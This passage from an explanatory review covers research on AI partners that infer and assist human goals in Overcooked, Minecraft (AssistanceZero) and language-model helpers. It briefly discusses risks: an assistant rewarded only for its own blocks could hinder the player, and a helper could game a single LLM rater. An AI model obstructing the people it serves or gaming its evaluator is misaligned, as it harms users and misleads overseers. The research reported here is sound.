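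Strouse and colleagues then had 114 people play 20 one-minute rounds each. Fictitious co-play scored higher on average than self-play, population training and training with a clone, and participants preferred it to all three. The comparison put training with a clone at a slight disadvantage, because the clone was built from half of just five recorded games per kitchen. Still, the study showed that an AI cook could learn to work with people without using recordings of them.

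The method requires a known, fixed reward. Strouse and colleagues say that their cooks adapt to a partner on a single task and do not infer human preferences in general.

### Partners who like tomatoes

The partners in a fictitious co-play pool differ in habits and skill, but they have all trained to maximize the same reward. Chao Yu, Jiaxuan Gao and colleagues showed the problem with this in *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, using a kitchen called *Distant Tomato*, where the cooks can make soup from three onions or three tomatoes but the tomatoes take longer to fetch. Every partner in the pool learned to make only onion soup, and so did the cook that trained with them. When its human partner put tomatoes in a pot, the cook added onions, and the mixed soup was worthless.

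Their solution, *Hidden-Utility Self-Play*, gives practice partners private tastes. Each such partner has a hidden reward

R_w = w · φ(s, a₁, a₂)

where φ records game events, such as picking up a tomato or delivering a soup, and w is a list of randomly chosen weights. A partner with a large weight on tomatoes will fetch them even when this costs the team points. Each odd partner trains alongside a teammate that wants only the game's points. The researchers then discard near-duplicates, mix the remaining partners half and half with ordinary ones to make a pool of 36, and train the final cook with them.

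How much this helped depended on the test partner. With clones of human players in *Coordination Ring*, the new cook and the old fictitious co-play cook scored about the same, 160.0 and 161.3 points. With a scripted player that only put tomatoes in the pot, the new cook scored 277.9 and the old one 15.6. With real people in *Distant Tomato*, the new cook put the wrong ingredient into a pot containing tomatoes 0.21 times on average, compared with 0.37 for the old one. It also correctly added a tomato 1.41 times on average, which the old cook never did.

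The gap with the scripted player is very large, but the designers' list of events can express a preference for tomatoes. It may not cover other preferences, such as keeping the kitchen tidy. The final cook's own reward is also still the game's score, which doesn't directly measure whether the partner gets what they want. The cook helps with tomato soup because that is the best way to score with such a partner.

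### What came next

Researchers now use fictitious co-play mainly as a baseline. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) replaces the fixed pool of partners with a model that generates new ones. *PopGen* (Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to describe styles of play, such as an "onion-to-pot master", and then write a program for each. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) varies the kitchens as well as the partners.

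PopGen's tests show a weakness in the older method, fictitious co-play. Most partners in the fictitious co-play pool had specialised in fetching onions, so the cook that trained with them rarely had to fetch one. When paired with four new scripted partners, that cook never put an onion in a pot, and it scored zero with its worst partner. The PopGen cook averaged 31.2 points with its worst partner, but the standard deviation across five training runs was 44.6, so the method is far from dependable. Teiletche and colleagues tested it only with artificial partners and acknowledge that it still needs a study with people.

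More varied practice partners do not always help. In *On the Interplay of Training Population Diversity, Theory of Mind, and Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hedayatian, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) built the most varied population in their comparison and found that it made coordination with strangers worse. They argue that the best practice partners are those that help a cook learn to infer what its partner is thinking.

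### Does *Overcooked* test coordination at all?

*OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) questions whether the original game is a suitable test of working with strangers. It argues that most failures happen because a cook is in a situation it has never seen, and that they would happen even if both cooks agreed on how to divide the work.

To test this, they trained ten cooks in ordinary self-play and ten with a change to the starting positions. At intervals during training, they had the cooks in the second group play one another, saved every tenth moment of those games, and used the saved moments as starting points for more self-play. The cooks never learned from playing with a stranger. They only practised, with their own copies, from the sort of situation that a stranger might create. Afterwards the researchers paired the cooks within each group. Average scores were:

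| Kitchen | Self-play: own copy | Self-play: strangers | Varied starts: own copy | Varied starts: strangers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

In two kitchens there was almost no problem to solve, and in *Forced Coordination* the varied starts nearly removed the problem. Gessler and colleagues conclude that the original game is not suitable for testing coordination with strangers. This conclusion is largely convincing and supports the alternative explanation that Carroll and colleagues had doubted, but it goes a bit too far for *Coordination Ring* and *Counter Circuit*, where gaps of 71 and 44 points remained. The saved moments also came from games between the same ten cooks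 that later met in the test, so the cooks had practised in situations that those strangers tend to create, and a person might create different ones. When Gessler and colleagues played with the cooks that Carroll and colleagues had released, leaving dishes on several counters was enough to stop those cooks making progress, even in *Cramped Room*.

Their new version makes the cooks depend on each other for information. Each cook sees only the squares nearby, the recipe varies, and only a cook close to a display can see which soup to make. There are three new types of kitchen:

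- In *Grounded Coordination*, the cook who knows the recipe can pay a few points to press a button that reveals it to the other.
- In *Test-Time Protocol Formation*, there is no button, but the cooks find out whether each delivery was correct and can use this to agree on a signal.
- In *Demo Cook*, the second cook has to infer the recipe from what the first one does, such as which ingredients go in the pot.

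Practising from varied starts no longer teaches cooks to work with strangers. In the simpler Test-Time kitchen, cooks trained this way averaged 161 points with their own copies but −55 with strangers, because they had invented private signals and kept delivering the wrong soup. Cooks trained with fictitious co-play scored only 35 with their own copies and 6 with strangers. Gessler and colleagues used a fairly small pool of partners for that training, however, and think a larger one might help.

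Demo Cook is the closest to goal inference, since one cook knows the goal and the other has to work it out. Varied starts helped more here. In the simpler version, they raised the score with strangers from 36 to 112, compared with 170 when a cook played with a copy of itself. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) uses the same kitchen to test whether cooks coordinate better when they learn to attend to the same objects.

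### MindZero: learning to infer goals without labels

Two studies from June 2026 use language models as helpers. *MindZero* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to keep guessing a person's goal while the person works. The model learns from the person's actions alone, whereas such training normally requires many recordings labelled with the person's true goal, which are expensive and often unreliable.

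At each step the model lists several possible goals mᵢ and gives each a probability qᵢ. Its reward is

R = Σ qᵢ log[ P(actions | mᵢ) × P(mᵢ) ] − Σ qᵢ log qᵢ

The first sum rewards goals that are plausible in advance and would explain the person's actions. The second term rewards the model for spreading probability over several goals, which discourages it from becoming certain too early.

The soup cook from the theory section shows how this works. Each soup has a prior probability of 0.5, and the cook has taken one step towards the tomatoes, which has a probability of 0.8 if the cook is making tomato soup and 0.3 if the cook is making onion soup. With natural logarithms, a model that is certain of tomato gets a reward of −0.92, and one that splits its probability evenly gets −0.71. The model gets the highest possible reward, −0.60, by giving tomato a probability of 0.727, which is also the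 answer from Bayes' rule. Training therefore teaches the model to approximate Bayes' rule in one quick pass, without doing the calculation each time.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues tested their helpers in a grid world, where a simulated person brings two coloured blocks together, and in a simulated home, where the person does chores such as setting the table. They measured how much faster the person finished with help:

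| Source of the goal guess | Grid world speedup (%) | Home speedup (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 0.0 | −2.2 |
| Small Qwen3 model, untrained | 1.4 | 2.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.0 | 9.4 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.0 | 17.7 |
| Small Qwen3 model with MindZero | 23.0 | 19.1 |

GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Flash, both since superseded, failed in the grid world because their guesses about what the player wanted kept changing. The helper turned one way and then the other, and never picked up a block before the task ended. The researchers ran both models without extended reasoning because the helper had to act in real time.

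The model helped much more when it considered several possible goals. In the simulated home, the speedup fell from 19.1 to 10.3 per cent when the model could name only one goal, and to 5.2 per cent without the reward for spreading its probability across goals. The gains from training also depended on the starting model. A small Llama model that first had to learn the answer format improved only from 2.3 to 4.3 per cent.

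MindZero needs no labels, but it still needs a model of human behaviour to supply P(actions | mᵢ). In the grid world this is a planning program, and in the home it is another language model. That language model also judges whether each goal makes sense, because otherwise the helper could score well by guessing that the person wants every object in the house, which would explain almost any action. If these judgements are wrong about people, the helper will learn the same mistakes.

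In a small but encouraging test with 12 people at Johns Hopkins University, the MindZero helper made participants 19.7 per cent faster in the simulated home, compared with 2.6 per cent for the untrained model and 23.4 per cent for Gemini-3-Flash. The difference between MindZero and Gemini-3-Flash was not statistically significant.

### CollabBench: simulated players with personalities

In *CollabBench* (2026), both players know the goal, and the difficulty comes from the partner's personality. The paper gave language models low, medium or high levels of each of the "Big Five" personality traits, which include extraversion and openness, and had them play. It grouped similar behaviour, turned each group into a written profile, and used a language model to discard profiles whose players acted out of character. Another model, DeepSeek-V3.1, then played these characters in a household game and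 a version of *Overcooked* with messaging.

The games were harder when the artificial partners had personalities. Household tasks took 9.3 per cent more steps than with ordinary artificial partners, and *Overcooked* scores were 23.1 per cent lower.

The researchers then trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, with a reward for finishing the task and a social reward for sending messages and for a language model's rating of how helpful, trustworthy and empathetic the helper was at each step. Averaged over both games, task performance improved by 19.5 per cent and the social ratings by 24.4 per cent. When they removed the social reward, the helper still became more efficient but gradually stopped communicating and played as if it were alone.

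These figures are weaker evidence of how well the helpers would work with strangers than they seem. The household training used slightly altered versions of the test players' profiles, and the *Overcooked* training used all five of the test kitchens. DeepSeek-V3.1 both played the partner and rated the helper, so a helper could score well by learning to write text that this one model rates highly. The researchers acknowledge that messages can become formulaic and that the ratings need checking against human judgement.

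They also tested the household game with 15 people, who each played with the original model, the fully trained one and one trained without the social reward. Both trained versions reduced the number of steps. People rated the fully trained version higher for helpfulness, trust and empathy, and described the version without the social reward as efficient but cold. So the social reward made an improvement that people noticed, at least in this small group with an average age of about 22.

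### What artificial players leave out

A simulated player has only the goals and annoyances that its maker gave it. The tomato study shows how much this can affect the result. The two cooks had similar scores when paired with clones of human players or with real people who chose to make onion soup, but with the tomato script, one scored almost eighteen times as much as the other. A researcher who had used only one of these partners could have concluded that the new method was a breakthrough or that it made no difference, depending on the partner.

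Clones come from real play but copy only part of it, so they may not fully avoid the problem. Yu and colleagues found that their clones covered a narrow range of what people did. The human models used to train assistants in Minecraft may have the same limitation.

Annoyance is even harder to simulate. In MindZero's simulations, a wrong guess only wastes time. Someone laying a table might finish sooner with a helper and still wish it would leave the plates alone, but measured by speedup, the helper would have succeeded. A designer could add a simulated player who resents help, but would first have to find out from real people how many feel that way and what causes it.

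## The Minecraft building assistant, in simulation and with people

Laidlaw and colleagues trained their Minecraft assistant with artificial players and then tested it with real ones, so their study directly checks whether help learned in simulation is useful to people. Their problem also has more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier work on assistance games.

### The building task

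The game takes place in a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 positions, each holding one of ten block types, including air. At every step a player can do nothing, move in one of six directions, break a block or place one. The program treats each combination of position and block type as a separate action, so there are over 20,000 possible actions, but only a few are valid at any moment. Both players have unlimited blocks, which makes the assistant's job harder because it can't help just by fetching materials.

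The goals are houses that people built in an earlier project, where they could make any house they liked. Laidlaw and colleagues shrank some of the larger houses to fit the grid and kept a separate set for testing. Only the player sees the goal house, as a transparent blueprint. Some tasks, such as digging out a foundation, require little knowledge of the plan, while adding the final decorations requires a lot.

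The reward depends on the *edit distance* d(s, θ), the smallest number of place and break actions that would turn the current state s into the goal θ. If s′ is the state after both players have acted, the reward is

R = d(s, θ) − d(s′, θ)

The reward is the same whichever player makes a change. The paper's formula has the two terms in reverse order, which would reward the players for moving away from the goal. This is evidently a mistake, because the paper's text gives +1 for correct changes.

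### Why ordinary reinforcement learning did almost nothing

The researchers first tried *proximal policy optimization* (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm that adjusts a policy directly from the rewards it receives. When PPO could see the blueprint, it completed 96 per cent of a house in five minutes, while people completed 42 per cent.

The basic PPO assistant did not help when it could not see the blueprint. The artificial player in this test, a behaviour-cloned model, completed 70.8 per cent of the house alone, using 200 place and break actions. With the assistant, the player completed 71.6 per cent and used 203 actions, and the assistant's own contribution was zero.

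Laidlaw and colleagues think the reward was too noisy to learn from. It depends partly on what the player does, and even a sensible guess by the assistant is sometimes wrong. A block that is right with probability p earns p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 points on average, so placing it gains points only if it is right more than half the time. An untrained assistant is right far less often than that. Early in training, it therefore mainly learns that building loses points, and it stops building before it has learned to predict the plan.

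The researchers tried 21 versions of PPO training. The best one removed the network's memory, rewarded the assistant only for its own blocks and added a training signal for choosing the right block type. That assistant built 7.2 per cent of the house and reduced the player's actions to 191. The worst version did so much damage that its contribution was −14.4 per cent.

### Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks

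Laidlaw and colleagues warn that one of these changes, giving the assistant points only for its own blocks, could be dangerous. The assistant may learn to keep the human from acting so that it can take those actions itself.

Under the shared reward, the assistant earns a point for each correct block, no matter who places it. Under the own-action reward, it earns points only for its own actions, so each correct block the player places leaves one fewer point for it to earn. The assistant could therefore gain by hindering the player. It would also benefit from the player's mistakes, because it earns a point for breaking a misplaced block, whereas under the shared reward the mistake and the repair cancel out.

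The researchers do not report seeing an assistant do this, and the assistants they trained this way built too little to do much harm. A developer might still make the change, because without it the PPO assistant either just moved around or repeatedly placed and broke the same block.

The shared reward removes the incentive to obstruct the player, but it doesn't give the assistant a reason to leave the player anything to do. An assistant that built the whole house by itself would score very well, but many people play Minecraft because they like building, and they might well mind having it done for them. Ellis and colleagues later objected more generally that training on an inferred reward often encourages assistants to finish tasks on their own.

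### How AssistanceZero works

The method that succeeded, AssistanceZero, extends AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at Go and chess. AlphaZero chooses moves by *tree search*, simulating many possible continuations and concentrating on the promising ones. To do this, it must know what each move leads to and how good the result is. The building assistant knows neither, because the next state depends on what the player does and the reward depends on the hidden blueprint.

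AssistanceZero uses a neural network to predict the missing information. The network takes the history of the game so far and produces four outputs:

- a policy for the assistant
- a value, which estimates the total discounted reward still to come
- a goal prediction, which gives a probability to each block type at each position in the finished house
- a prediction of the player's next action

The assistant in the theory section needed a list of possible goals, but nobody could list 10⁴⁰⁰ houses. The network instead predicts the goal separately at each of the 1,100 positions. These predictions are enough to calculate the expected reward of an action, because each position adds separately to the edit distance. The network still learns what to expect from a collection of houses, so it would presumably be much less help to someone building a ship.

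Before each move, the program runs the following search 100 times during training, or 20 times when it plays in real time:

1. Starting from the current history h, it picks the assistant action a with the highest value of

   Q(h, a) + c × π(a | h) × √(Σ N(h, b)) / (1 + N(h, a))

Q is the average result of the action in the search so far, π is the network's policy, N counts how often the search has tried an action, and the sum runs over all the assistant's actions b. The first term favours actions that have turned out well. The second favours actions that have a high probability under the policy but that the search has rarely tried, and c sets its weight.
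2. It draws an action for the player from the network's prediction and works out the new state.
3. It estimates the reward by averaging over the goal prediction. If the network gives an 80 per cent chance that a position should hold stone and a 20 per cent chance that it should stay empty, placing stone there has an expected reward of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6.
4. It repeats these steps until it reaches a history it has not searched. There it uses the value output to estimate the reward from the rest of the game, then updates Q for every action along the way.

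The assistant then favours the actions that the search tried most often. Later goal predictions also use the simulated player actions, so the assistant, unlike the dog in *Collaborative Ghostbuster*, can take into account what it would learn by watching the player.

To train the network, the assistant plays with an artificial player on randomly chosen houses. An algorithm then adjusts the network to reduce the following loss, averaged over the time steps in the recorded games:

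L = λ₁ KL(π_search ‖ π) + λ₂ (V − G)² − λ₃ log P(θ | h) + λ₄ KL(P(θ | h) ‖ P_old(θ)) − λ₅ log P(aᴴ | h)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, and the λs set the weight of each term.

- The first term moves the policy towards the choices that the search made.
- The second moves the value V towards G, the discounted reward that actually followed.
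- The third penalizes the network for giving the true house a low probability. The training algorithm therefore uses the blueprint, but the assistant never sees it while playing.
- The fourth keeps the goal prediction close to the one the network made when the game took place. The researchers added it because the network tended to overfit to the houses it had seen most recently.
- The fifth penalizes the network for giving a low probability to what the player actually did.

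Memory was essential. In a smaller set of tests, the full assistant built 25.2 per cent of the house, while a version without memory contributed −0.6 per cent. Removing the fourth term cut the full assistant's share to 18.1 per cent, but the margins of error overlap, so the evidence that the term helps is weaker.

AssistanceZero built 27 per cent of the house when paired with the artificial player that PPO had failed to help. Together they completed 79.8 per cent of it, and the player's actions fell from 200 to 158. The assistant did just as well when the researchers switched off the search during testing and let it act on the policy alone, so the search is evidently useful during training but unnecessary afterwards. This also means that AssistanceZero didn't beat PPO only by doing more computation before each move.

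### Choosing an artificial player

All of this depends on the artificial player behaving something like a person. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight human models. Two, trained with PPO and AlphaZero, learned to maximize the reward. Three were behaviour clones, which learned from 18 recorded sessions with five people. The person built alone in half of the sessions and had help in the rest from an experienced Minecraft player who couldn't see the blueprint. One clone learned from the solo sessions, one from the assisted sessions and one from both.

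The last three models used *piKL*, which combines imitation with search. A piKL player searches ahead for actions that earn reward, starting from the probabilities that a behaviour clone gives them. The resulting policy roughly maximizes reward minus a penalty for departing from the clone. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) had earlier applied piKL to games including chess, Go and Hanabi.

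The researchers used *cross-entropy* to measure how well each model predicted people's actions. Cross-entropy is the average of −log P(a), where P(a) is the probability the model gave to the action the person took, so lower is better. The researchers had each model build houses alone, trained an assistant with each model, and tested each assistant with all eight models. The table shows one model of each kind, using the clone and piKL versions that learned from all 18 sessions. Its last column gives the median number of actions that the artificial players took with the resulting assistant, compared with 241 when they built alone.

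| Human model | Prediction error | House built after 5 min (%) | After 10 min (%) | After 20 min (%) | Player's actions with resulting assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 96 | 99 | 100 | 227 |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 97 | 100 | 100 | 212 |
| Behaviour clone | 1.89 | 17 | 41 | 71 | 201 |
| piKL | 1.98 | 44 | 75 | 91 | 182 |
| Real people | – | 42 | 80 | 95 | – |

The reward-maximizing models predicted people's actions very poorly. If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, an error of 1.89 corresponds to a probability of about 15 per cent for the action the person actually took. AlphaZero's error corresponds to about one in 1,000, and PPO's to about one in 200,000.

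The behaviour clone was the best predictor, but after ten minutes it had built only about half as much as a person. The researchers scored its predictions one action at a time, always from a situation that a real person had reached. When the clone plays by itself, it continues from wherever its own last action left it. A small mistake puts it in a slightly unusual situation, where its next prediction is a bit worse, and the errors accumulate. An assistant that practises with this clone therefore learns to help somebody who makes much slower progress than real players do.

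Search largely fixes this, because a piKL player can look ahead when it has drifted off course and find an action that makes progress. It predicts individual actions slightly less well, since people don't always take the action a search would rate highest. The researchers could adjust how much weight the player gave to the clone. With more weight, its prediction error fell to 1.91, but it had built only 65 per cent of the house after ten minutes. It built 82 per cent with less weight, though its error rose to 2.28. They chose a setting in between that roughly matched the speed of real people.

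Even among models of the same kind, the better predictor did not always produce the better assistant. Laidlaw and colleagues found that the clone trained only on the assisted sessions predicted less accurately than the clone trained on all the data, but produced a better assistant, with a median of 190 actions against 201. One possible reason is that the assisted sessions recorded how people behave when they have help.

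*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) reports that, for language assistants, larger simulators trained on human data imitated users more accurately and produced stronger assistants, but larger models that only played the role of a user did not. The Minecraft results are compatible with this, but they suggest that a developer should also watch the simulated player complete a whole task before trusting it.

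The assistant trained with the piKL player in the table made more work for another artificial player, the PPO player, which needed 389 actions to build alone and 450 with the assistant. This shows that an assistant can hinder a player whose style is far from that of the player it trained with. The result may not matter much in practice, because the PPO player behaves nothing like a person.

### Comparison with assistants that imitate

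Laidlaw and colleagues then compared AssistanceZero with two assistants trained roughly the way language models are. For the first, they had the behaviour clone build 10,000 houses, removed the blueprints from the recordings and trained a network to predict the builder's next action. This assistant acts only when it predicts the next action with high confidence, much like programmers' autocomplete tools.

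The second assistant started from this network and received *supervised fine-tuning*, which is further training on examples of the desired behaviour, in this case the recordings of the human expert helping. The researchers tried 540 combinations of training settings to find a good one.

They tested all three assistants with the piKL player on houses that none of them had seen:

| Assistant | House completed (%) | Player's actions | Built by assistant (%) |
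|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0 | 245 | – |
| Predicts the builder | 89.8 | 240 | 2.3 |
| Fine-tuned on the expert | 90.4 | 241 | 2.9 |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6 | 179 | 26.0 |

AssistanceZero saved the player 66 actions, or 27 per cent, while the assistants trained by imitation saved four or five. However, the fine-tuned assistant had only nine recorded sessions of expert help to learn from. AssistanceZero had about eight million time steps of practice, calculated from its training settings, and was also trained using the true blueprints. The comparison is therefore good evidence for practising help in simulation but weaker evidence against imitating experts, which might work much better with thousands of recordings.

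### The study with people

The human study had 16 participants. Each was assigned a different house and built it five times, the first time for practice. They then built it alone, with the fine-tuned assistant, with AssistanceZero and with a human expert, in an order that varied between participants. People get faster with repetition, and varying the order kept this from consistently favouring one condition. Participants were told nothing about the assistants, including whether they differed. Like the AI assistants, the human expert could not see the blueprint.

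After each round, participants rated the assistant's helpfulness from 1 to 5. The averages, with 90 per cent confidence intervals, were:

- 1.7 ± 0.3 for the fine-tuned assistant
- 3.1 ± 0.4 for AssistanceZero
- 4.0 ± 0.5 for the human expert

Participants also placed and broke significantly fewer blocks with AssistanceZero than when they built alone (p < 0.05). The test was one-sided, meaning it checked only for a reduction, which makes significance easier to reach than in a test for a difference in either direction.

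AssistanceZero's help carried over from artificial players to real ones. It closed more than half of the gap in ratings between the fine-tuned assistant and the human expert, even though the artificial player it practised with was based on recordings of just five people. But its score of 3.1 is only the middle of the scale. The expert had the same information and was clearly better, so there was more to learn from the players' actions than the assistant learned.

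### Learning from corrections

Participants were particularly impressed by how AssistanceZero responded to corrections, as in Laidlaw and colleagues' example of the walls built one block too tall.

The assistant's response to corrections probably comes from its goal prediction, since the loss function has no term for corrections. The network's input includes which player last changed each position, which is enough information to tell when a player has broken a block that the assistant placed. People rarely break such a block if it belongs there. Since the walls of a house are usually level, evidence that one block is too high is also evidence about its neighbours.

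With some invented numbers, suppose the assistant gives a 70 per cent chance to tall walls and 30 per cent to short ones. The player would break a top block with probability 0.01 if the walls should be tall and 0.20 if they should be short. After the player breaks one, the probability of short walls is

(0.3 × 0.20) / (0.3 × 0.20 + 0.7 × 0.01) = 0.90

Before the correction, breaking another top block was worth 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 points. Now it is worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 points, so one action by the player has made it worthwhile for the assistant to fix the entire wall.

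This is much more useful than only undoing the mistake someone points out, but the assistant has to generalize correctly. If a player removes one block to make a window, the same reasoning could lead the assistant to remove blocks that should stay.

### What the study leaves open

Sixteen people are enough to detect a big difference between assistants, but too few to show who benefits and who finds the help irritating. The main objective measure was the number of blocks that participants placed and broke. It leaves out walking, waiting and checking the assistant's work, so a player could place and break fewer blocks without saving much effort.

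The task is easier for the assistant than ordinary Minecraft would be, because each participant had a complete blueprint that never changed and had already built the house once before receiving any help. Someone playing for fun may start with a vague idea of a cottage and decide on the roof when they get there. The assistant would then have to help before the player had fully settled on a goal, and it might influence that goal by building something the player decides to keep.

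Players and assistants could not talk to each other, so a player who wanted a tall tower had to start building it and hope the assistant would infer the goal. This restriction, which also applied to the human expert, is useful for testing inference from actions, but it probably makes all the helpers look worse than they would in a game with voice chat.

Laidlaw and colleagues did not run a full comparison with training on human ratings, known as *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). In this game, raters would have to judge single actions, more than half of which are usually movements, and it is hard to know whether a step left was better than a step up. They note that fine-tuning alone often comes close to RLHF in language models, but that does not establish which method would work better in this game.

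### Follow-up work in 2026

Nobody seems to have repeated the human study yet. The follow-ups from 2026 are mostly theoretical, and one describes a problem that could affect assistants like this one.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, study a tiny building task in which a person places one block and then a robot places the last one. Two blocks are already stacked at the start, and the finished shape can be flat or tall. The flat shape needs two more blocks at the side, while the tall shape needs one at the side and one on top.

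Suppose the robot starts with a 20 per cent belief in the flat shape and assumes that people build as if they were alone. Someone who wants the flat shape will place a block at the side. But someone who wants the tall shape could start with either block, so they would also place one at the side half the time. After seeing a block at the side, the robot's belief in the flat shape is

(0.2 × 1) / (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 0.33

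The robot therefore puts its block on top and completes the tall shape. If the person starts with a block on top instead, the robot places one at the side, which also completes the tall shape. The person cannot get the flat shape whatever they do. This happens whenever the robot initially gives the flat shape a probability below one third, and assuming that the person is more rational doesn't help.

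The robot can solve this by assuming that people choose their actions partly to inform it. Someone who wanted the tall shape would start with the block on top, because only the tall shape has a block there, so a block at the side must mean the flat shape. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this reasoning gives the best possible result in games where every goal has its own signal and signalling carries no penalty. They checked it by calculation, without human participants, so it is unclear how often real players would signal this way.

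Unlike the person in this example, the Minecraft players can undo a mistake by breaking the wrong block. But the piKL player that AssistanceZero practised with plans its actions as though the assistant will do nothing. Its search never picks a block to signal something to the assistant, so any signalling must come from the recordings of people who had a helper. An assistant trained with this player may miss hints that a human partner would pick up.

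In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study what an assistant can guarantee when it works with the same person over many rounds. They give efficient learning methods for the assistant and the person that, in the long run, achieve at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of the reward the best pair of policies would have earned. They also prove that guaranteeing a larger fraction is computationally intractable. This limit is for the worst case, and houses are much more predictable than that, so a Minecraft assistant need not fall that far short.

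Other work removes some of the study's restrictions. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) adapts assistance games to conversation, so that an assistant can ask what the user means. Its experiments, however, use a language model in place of the user. MindZero, from Zhang and colleagues, can be trained without the true goals that AssistanceZero requires.

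Only Gensyn, a company that builds a network for decentralized machine learning, has tried to bring the system to the public. Its announcement, *Introducing BlockAssist*, describes a Minecraft assistant based on the AssistanceZero setup. The assistant started with only basic knowledge of the game's commands and trained on recordings of its user's play. Players could upload their assistants and compare their progress on a leaderboard. The announcement gives no measurements of whether the assistants helped. Gensyn no longer actively maintains the project, according to its *BlockAssist (Paused)*.

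## Experiments pairing people with AI partners in cooking and card games

In the Minecraft study, only the player knew what the house should look like. In *Overcooked* and Hanabi, both players share the goal of scoring points, so experiments with these games mainly test whether a person can coordinate with an unfamiliar program, and also whether the person likes playing with it. Researchers have often treated the score as a good guide to whether people like a partner, but in Hanabi people strongly preferred one of two partners that scored about equally well.

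### Cross-Environment Co-Play

A cook that has practised with many partners in one kitchen may be useless in another. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025) took the opposite approach, training a cook in self-play across many kitchens, and found that it could cooperate with unfamiliar people. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* varies both. Its method, *Cross-Environment Co-Play*, works as follows:

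1. A program generates kitchens by moving the onions, pots and serving counters around. Six cooks learn separately, each in self-play across these kitchens.
2. The researchers save each cook early, midway and late in training, as in fictitious co-play, and freeze the 18 resulting partners.
3. A new cook trains with these partners, again across many kitchens. While it plays, it also has to predict the next state of the game.

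The new cook's training maximizes

E[ J(π, πₖ; m) ] − λ E[ −log p(s′ | z, a) ]

The first term is the joint return with partner πₖ in kitchen m, averaged over partners and kitchens. The second term, weighted by λ, penalizes poor predictions. The variable z is the network's internal summary of the game so far, a is the cook's own action, and s′ is the state that follows. The cook knows its own action but not its partner's. If the partner is about to drop an onion in a pot, the cook must anticipate this to predict the pot's contents correctly. The prediction task therefore trains the network to include information about the partner in z. When the researchers removed this task, the cooks coordinated worse with unfamiliar AI partners.

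The researchers first tried the method in a simple game where two players must meet at one of two locations. Self-play and fictitious co-play both failed when the locations were new. The 2025 method handled new locations but did worse with new partners, and when both were new it scored about half as much as Cross-Environment Co-Play. So varied surroundings alone did not stop self-play agents from forming habits that new partners didn't share.

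For the main test, the researchers recruited 73 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. After a tutorial, each person played in either *Coordination Ring* or *Counter Circuit*, completing one game of 200 time steps with each of six AI cooks in random order. The other five cooks came from the 2025 method, fictitious co-play, two methods that deliberately make the practice partners more varied, and one that rewards the cook for identifying its partner.

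Cross-Environment Co-Play scored significantly higher than all five. After each game, participants rated seven aspects of their partner on five-point scales. They rated Cross-Environment Co-Play the most adaptive, the least frustrating and the least likely to get in their way.

The result is more impressive because the new cook had not trained in either kitchen, while four of its five rivals had trained in the kitchen where they were tested. The new cook's practice partners were also not especially varied. The researchers measured how differently partners acted in the same situation, and the average was 0.30 for the new method, 0.31 for fictitious co-play and 0.43 for the most varied population. This fits Hedayatian and colleagues' finding that more variety among partners does not always help, and suggests that much of the benefit came from the varied kitchens and the prediction task.

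However, each person spent only 200 time steps with each cook, half the length of a round in Carroll and colleagues' experiment. The study also used only two kitchens in one game, which is a narrow test of a method meant to generalize across environments. The researchers point to newer versions of *Overcooked* in which players cannot see everything.

### Evidence that the cook tracks its partner's skill

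The researchers also looked for signs that the cook distinguishes between good and bad partners. They trained a simple classifier to predict from z whether the cook's partner came from the early, middle or late stage of training. The classifier did better than chance throughout the game and improved as the game went on. The same test on a cook from the 2025 method found no such improvement.

A network can contain information without using it, so the researchers then compared what the cook did in identical situations with partners of different skill. In all five standard kitchens, its actions depended on the partner's training stage more than chance would explain. In one situation in *Coordination Ring*, the cook holds an onion, the upper pot needs one more onion, and the nearer pot needs two. With a skilled partner, the cook uses the nearer pot, apparently because it can rely on the partner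 to finish filling it. With a beginner, it walks to the upper pot so that at least one soup starts cooking.

The evidence from people is weaker. When the researchers applied the same classifier to games with human partners, the people it labelled late-stage reported the most experience with *Overcooked* on average, but the labels matched reported experience only loosely. The cook also predicted people's movements better than chance, and its predictions were more accurate in games with higher scores.

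Estimating skill helps an AI assist someone, but it is much less than inferring their goal. An AI cook that recognizes a beginner still doesn't know whether the beginner wants to make tomato soup. The researchers acknowledge that z represents broad skill, not a particular partner's intentions.

### Showing people what the AI will do next

Coordination can also improve if the person gets better at predicting what the AI will do. Wang, Chen and colleagues tested this in *On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination* (2024) by drawing an AI cook's predicted moves on the screen.

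The AI cook had no plan to display because its network produced only one action at a time. Wang and colleagues therefore trained a separate program on recordings of the cook playing with copies of itself and with other AI partners. This program used the last ten time steps to predict the cook's next three actions, which appeared in the kitchen as arrows and icons. The approach needed only recordings, so it could work for almost any AI partner.

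The experiment had 87 participants in three groups. One group saw the predictions, another saw random ones and the third saw none. Everyone played two 80-second rounds in each of five kitchens, one with a self-play cook and one with a fictitious co-play cook.

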